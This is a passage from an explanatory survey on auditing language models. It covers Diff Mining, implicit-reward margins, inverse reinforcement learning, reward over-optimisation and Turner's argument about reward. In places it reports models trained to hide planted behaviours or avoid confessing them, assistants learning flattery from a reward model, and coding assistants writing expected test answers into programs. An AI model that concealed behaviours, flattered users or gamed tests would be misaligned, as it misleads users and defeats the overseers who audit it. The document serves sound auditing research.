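Diff Mining needs both models' logits for the whole vocabulary, so a service that returns only a few likely tokens isn't enough. The models also have to share a tokenizer, or the auditor can't match their scores. The method doesn't need either model's weights, and running it on 30,000 positions takes little compute.

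Comparing a model with its reference can't separate preference training from other fine-tuning. When Kocher and colleagues compared Llama 70B with a version trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". In a model trained on documents about baking and code comments, one group of raised tokens was almost entirely fragments in capitals from the documents' headings. Mixing ordinary web text into fine-tuning often raised pornographic words, perhaps because it undid some of the base model's training to avoid them.

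The game model has the same ambiguity. Its colour words relate to a bias that the researchers had tried to keep out of the preference pairs, so the documents are the more likely source. The prominence of "AI" probably comes from the documents too, and the last stage taught the model to avoid discussing the documents' main subject. As with any multi-stage training, comparing the first and last models mixes the effects of the stages. *When are concealment features learned* uses the replication's three released checkpoints, one from after each stage. An auditor could compare the second with the first to isolate the DPO stage that taught the biases, and might get a quite different list of tokens.

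The method also cannot distinguish a preference from a topic that the model now mentions more. "Chocolate" could rise because the assistant puts it in recipes or because it was trained on many documents about chocolate in recipes. The method also counts only tokens that rise, but some habits should make a word less frequent. For example, an assistant that has learned not to send people to a doctor should write "doctor" less often. Listing the tokens that fall most as well would be an easy improvement.

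The game model's reliance on documents may also make it unusually easy to audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, using documents for some and example conversations for others. They gave an AI agent various tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour. When models had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession, tools that use a model's internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 47% on those trained on documents, but left it at about 34% on those trained on conversations. Ordinary preference pairs are more like the conversations, since they contain examples of behaviour rather than descriptions. AuditBench did not include Diff Mining, so how well Diff Mining works on models trained on examples remains to be tested.

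A raised token is therefore most useful for choosing the next test. To test the replicated model, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues had Claude write 100 questions for each of ten biases, and a language model judged how often the replies followed the bias. Their instructions asked for questions where following the bias would be clearly inappropriate, such as requests for Caesar salad dressing or hummus for the chocolate bias. An auditor who got "chocolate" from Diff Mining could send similar requests to both the assistant and its reference model. If only the assistant adds chocolate to the hummus, fine-tuning has changed what it does as well as what it tends to mention.

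## Whether an assistant learns what its reward model rewards

Diff Mining starts from a trained assistant and infers what its training favoured. Someone who audits a reward model reasons in the other direction, predicting from a high score for flattery that the assistant will flatter. That prediction is only as reliable as the reinforcement learning that trains the assistant on the reward model's scores.

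### Comparing margins on the same pairs

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives a direct test. The auditor scores both replies in many pairs with the reward model, then computes the implicit reward of the same replies from the assistant and its reference model. At the optimum, the difference between the two replies' scores equals the difference between their implicit rewards for every pair.

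The reference must be the checkpoint that reinforcement learning used in its KL penalty. The table gives invented margins for two assistants trained against the same reward model.

| How the first reply differs from the second | Reward model's margin | Implicit margin, assistant A | Implicit margin, assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises a mistake instead of correcting it | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Uses bullet points | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
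| Is twice as long | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Opens with an apology | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Assistant A has acquired every preference at half strength. Early stopping could cause this, as could the auditor entering half the true β. Apart from the scale, the reward model describes A well. Assistant B's average margin of 0.40 is closer than A's 0.26 to the reward model's 0.53, but B has learned to write long replies and has hardly learned to flatter. The auditor should therefore compare the margins pair by pair.

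The derivation of the optimum also showed that an assistant's score falls short of the best possible one by β KL(π ‖ π*), which measures its total distance from the optimum. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses this identity to describe PPO, long the most popular reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, as minimising that divergence. But the shortfall is hard to calculate because the best possible score depends on the intractable Z(x). Even if it were known, the total wouldn't show which preferences the assistant had failed to learn.

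Experiments that compare the two sets of margins are hard to find. The closest ones compare assistants with human raters, or a model's internal activity with a known reward.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often assistants assign a higher probability to the reply that most raters preferred than to the other reply, and calculated how often the exact optimum would do so. If three-quarters of raters prefer a reply and β is 0.1, the optimum multiplies that reply's odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, enough to correct many of the reference model's wrong rankings. After an adjustment for length, Llama 2 7B Chat, an RLHF assistant, ranked 53% of pairs correctly, while the middle estimate for the optimum was 97%. For Zephyr 7B, trained with DPO, the figures were 54% and 98%.

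These gaps are large, but they don't measure what the margin test would. Chen and colleagues used the assistants' own probabilities instead of log-ratios, so they counted a pair as a failure when training had strengthened the preference for the better response but not enough to rank it first. They also calculated the optimum from raters' choices, not from the reward model that trained Llama 2. The assistants had probably learned from other comparisons, so the change of dataset may explain part of the gap.

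Marks and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews and knew the exact reward, because it was a sum of people's published ratings of individual words. Their probes estimated a reward for each word from the models' activity. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between these estimates and the true ratings was 0.09 for one model, and 0.04 and 0.02 for the other two. A tau of 0.09 means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. One probe's estimate for "precious" was −0.81, although the true rating was 2.7. The probes got the sign right for 76 to 92% of words, but their training procedure had supplied the sign.

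The models may have learned only that positive words get higher rewards than negative ones, or the probes may have been inaccurate. The estimates were more accurate for words that the trained model used often, which fits the idea that a model learns little from reinforcement learning about words it rarely produces. Computing log-ratios for the same words would have avoided the uncertainty about the probes.

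### What reinforcement learning can miss

Reinforcement learning uses only the replies that the assistant samples, so it can miss high-reward replies that the exact optimum takes into account. Suppose a nonsense string scores 8 points above ordinary replies, β is 0.2, and the reference model gives the string a probability of one in a trillion. The optimum multiplies the string's odds by exp(40), so an assistant at the optimum would write almost nothing else. But a training run that samples 10 million replies has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the string and starting to learn to prefer it. An auditor who found the string by searching the reward model would be wrong to expect the assistant to produce it.

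*It Takes Two* (2024) proposes a measure of mismatch between a reward model and an assistant. It combines the chance that the reward model misjudges a reply with the probability that the assistant writes it. Removing the data on which the two models were badly matched improved RLHF. An auditor could rank a reward model's faults in the same way, so that an error on common replies counts for more than a large error on replies the assistant almost never writes.

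The size of the reward margins also matters. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that when typical replies receive similar rewards, the objective is nearly flat and policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn slowly. Suppose a reward model prefers correct replies by a margin of 0.01 and long replies by a margin of 1. It could rank both kinds of pair perfectly in an accuracy test, but with β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of correct replies by only 1.1 and those of long replies by 22,000.

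Tuning also affects how much an assistant learns. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) cites studies in which RLHF outperformed DPO once developers had tuned PPO's settings properly. The same reward model can therefore have different effects when two developers tune PPO differently.

### Working back from replies to a reward

An auditor who can sample an assistant's replies but can't obtain its probabilities has no log-ratios to compare. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method from robotics and control theory, works from behaviour alone. It treats the observed actions as an expert's and looks for a reward that would make them good choices.

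Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied the method to two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters. They first trained the models with PPO and a KL penalty, using a reward that was higher for less toxic text. They then tried to recover that reward as

R̂(o) = w · h(o) + b

Here o is a piece of text and h(o) is its hidden representation in the frozen base model. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that harmless text from the PPO-trained model scores higher than toxic text from the model before PPO. If x is the harmless text's score minus the toxic text's score, the basic loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, so it is twice as steep when the toxic text scores higher. The main experiments used a steeper penalty and a minimum margin.

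On 500 held-back sentences, the recovered reward for the smaller model distinguished toxic from harmless text 84% of the time, and the one for the larger model 89%. Both were slightly more accurate than the original reward, so they must have disagreed with it on some sentences. The figures measure how well the recovered rewards predict toxicity labels, not how closely they match the reward that trained the model.

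The selection of the texts is a bigger problem. In a small demonstration with sentences such as "The {entity} is {adjective}", Joselowitz and colleagues kept only the harmless outputs from after PPO and only the toxic outputs from before it. Sorting text this way will recover a reward against toxicity whether or not PPO taught one. The main experiments appear to have used labelled sentences from a public toxicity dataset as stand-ins for ideal outputs. An auditor who didn't know the reward would have to use unsorted outputs. When the outputs mixed toxic and harmless text, the smaller model's recovered reward was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

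Several rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a recovered reward after each of 60 passes through the data. The eight they show classified toxicity about equally well but gave different scores. Some gave harmless text high positive scores, and others gave toxic text large negative ones. Joselowitz and colleagues interpret the differences as a range of human preferences, with the second group more conservative. But if one reward gives harmless text 5 and toxic text −1, and another gives them 1 and −5, adding 4 to every score turns the second reward into the first, so the two express the same preferences.

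Other ambiguities do matter. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 10) put three replies in the same order, so a method that only requires better replies to score higher can't distinguish them. Log-ratios could distinguish them, because the two rewards lead to different probabilities. But log-ratios can't reveal a part of the reward that the assistant was unable to act on, as with the restricted assistant in the length example.

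### Toxicity before and after training

To trace a preference from a reward model into an assistant, an auditor needs to know how strong the preference is in the reward model and how the assistant behaves before and after training. Joselowitz and colleagues provide most of this for toxicity. They also used the recovered rewards to train models, including some rewards recovered from poor examples. The table gives the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts, with the spread over 15 runs.

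| Stage | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After training with the original reward | 6.7% ± 0.4 | 22.2% ± 1.2 |
| After training with a good recovered reward | 6.2% ± 1.0 | 22.3% ± 0.6 |
| After training with a poor recovered reward | 16.5% ± 3.2 | 23.6% ± 0.5 |

Training with the original reward nearly halved toxic output in the smaller model but reduced it by only about a sixteenth in the larger one. Someone auditing the good recovered rewards would have expected the opposite. The larger model's reward was more accurate and separated harmless from toxic sentences by an average of 26 points, compared with 10 for the smaller model's, though the two scales differ. The poor reward apparently made the smaller model more toxic and left the larger one almost unchanged. So a faulty reward can make an assistant worse, but the size of the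 effect can differ greatly between assistants.

These models are tiny by current standards, and toxicity is easier to measure than flattery. OpenAI published no comparable figures for flattery after the GPT-4o incident.

### When more reward makes replies worse

An assistant can learn to earn a high reward and still write worse replies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, called over-optimisation, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter assistant against them, using PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n replies and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

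With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score R followed these curves:

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on factors such as the proxy's size and training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. A 6-billion-parameter assistant peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller one.

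Over-optimisation is strong evidence that a reward model can stop predicting people's judgements, but not that the assistant has ignored the reward model. In these experiments the assistant learned to produce more of what the reward model rewarded, including what it rewarded by mistake. Auditing the reward model could therefore reveal a great deal about the assistant, provided that the auditor scored the unusual replies the assistant had learned to write, which might not appear at all in pairs held back from before training.

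A second reward model can help detect the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), another survey, describes an experiment that compared scores from the preference model used in training with those from a separate one. The scores agreed early in training but diverged at high rewards, where the training model's scores were too high. Larger preference models were more robust.

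Gao and colleagues' results also allow an indirect margin test. For a given KL divergence, no assistant can get a higher average reward than one whose log-ratio margins are proportional to the reward margins. But best-of-n reached the same proxy score as PPO with much less KL divergence, so the PPO assistants' log-ratio margins can't have been proportional to the proxy's reward margins. Training must also have changed the assistants in ways that the reward doesn't explain.

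Most of those runs had no explicit KL penalty, so the theory didn't predict that the margins would agree. Adding a penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which suggests that it moved the assistants closer to the theoretical optimum. It didn't measurably improve the gold score at the same divergence. Its effect on quality was like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

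### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in direct losses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

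As the models moved further from their reference, the win rate again rose and then fell. With weak penalties, performance often peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter models deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The results support the claim that both methods have a similar problem, but don't establish that they follow exactly the same law.

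For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO the relationship was weak, and it appeared only because larger models did better on both measures. An auditor would therefore learn almost nothing from pair accuracy about which checkpoint writes the best summaries.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also tested how closely the log-ratio followed the length of a reply, by fitting a straight line relating the two across summaries that each model had written. Length explained more of the variation in the log-ratio for smaller models and for models kept close to their reference. They suggest that models with limited capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference, rely on simple features such as length. Adding a length penalty changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation.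 These results concern length within the implicit reward, so they don't show a bias passing from a separate reward model into an assistant.

They attribute the decline to the pairs constraining the assistant too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. The reference model makes the first two equally likely, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring the first reply to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the assistant also makes those two replies equally likely. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) therefore give the same loss, even though nobody judged the third reply. In a small artificial task, all three losses moved probability to sequences that were absent from the data. That is another reason to include the assistant's own replies among the probes.

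### Turner's argument about reward

Even if the margins agreed on every tested pair, an auditor wouldn't know how the assistant would behave on a new kind of prompt. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes what a network does without necessarily becoming its goal. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward when it must choose between getting reward and completing the task.

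One of his examples is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the rubbish going in. Since those computations concerned rubbish and bins, training gives the AI no particular tendency to seek the button. Policy-gradient training of a language model works similarly:

change in weights ∝ (reward − average reward) × ∇ log π(y | x)

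The reward sets the direction and size of the update, but it isn't part of the text that the assistant reads.

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argues that this needn't produce networks that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. He compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but didn't produce people who care about that above all else. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't show that real networks will pursue reward either, because they require an agent to explore far more than a real one could.

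A reward model that favours flattery leaves the same uncertainty. An assistant might learn to praise the user, to agree with the user, or to give whatever answer seems likely to please. All three habits could earn the same scores in training, so those scores can't show which one the assistant learned. If a writer asks for harsh criticism of a draft, an assistant that learned to praise will praise it anyway, while one that learned to please will criticise it.

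The pseudonymous writer gwern argued in reply that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, describes the disagreement and invites proofs or experiments that could resolve it. Turner limits his claim to methods such as PPO that don't plan with a model of their environment. In best-of-n sampling, the user sees whichever of the n sampled replies the reward model scores highest, so an audit of the reward model directly describes part of the deployed system.

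Other critics cite reward hacking, such as coding assistants that write the expected test answers into a program. Turner answers that finding an unintended solution to a task differs from seeking the reward signal for its own sake. He has also accepted that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which makes reward-seeking more plausible than he thought in 2022.

Some of the dispute is about what "target" means. *Two notions of a goal*, also on LessWrong, distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the metric training uses to judge its success. After training, only the agent's actions are left to optimise. PPO can therefore search for an assistant that earns high reward and produce one that pursues something else. Auditors can accept this without deciding whether any current assistant seeks reward, because several habits can earn the same score.

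### From a reward-model audit to a prediction

Lambert's early case for auditing reward models assumed that reinforcement learning extracts all the information in them. In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra are more doubtful. They point out that no numerical link between the reward model, the assistant and the final evaluations guarantees that improving one will improve another, a problem they call objective mismatch. They discuss Llama 2's refusal to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process as one sign of imperfect RLHF, but they don't trace the refusal to a measured reward margin.

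An auditor can still use the formula for the optimum to predict the assistant's behavior from a reward-model finding. For example, if the reward model scores flattery 1.5 higher than correction and β is 0.5, a model that flattered 10% of mistaken users before reinforcement learning and corrected the rest should flatter 69% of them at the optimum. The auditor can check this prediction by sending the same prompts to the trained assistant.

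If the assistant flatters 65% of users, it has largely learned the reward model's preference, and repairing that preference should be a priority. A rate of only 12% would mean that the reward-model audit described this assistant poorly. The reward model's fault could still affect a longer training run or another assistant, so the developer should correct it before using the reward model again.
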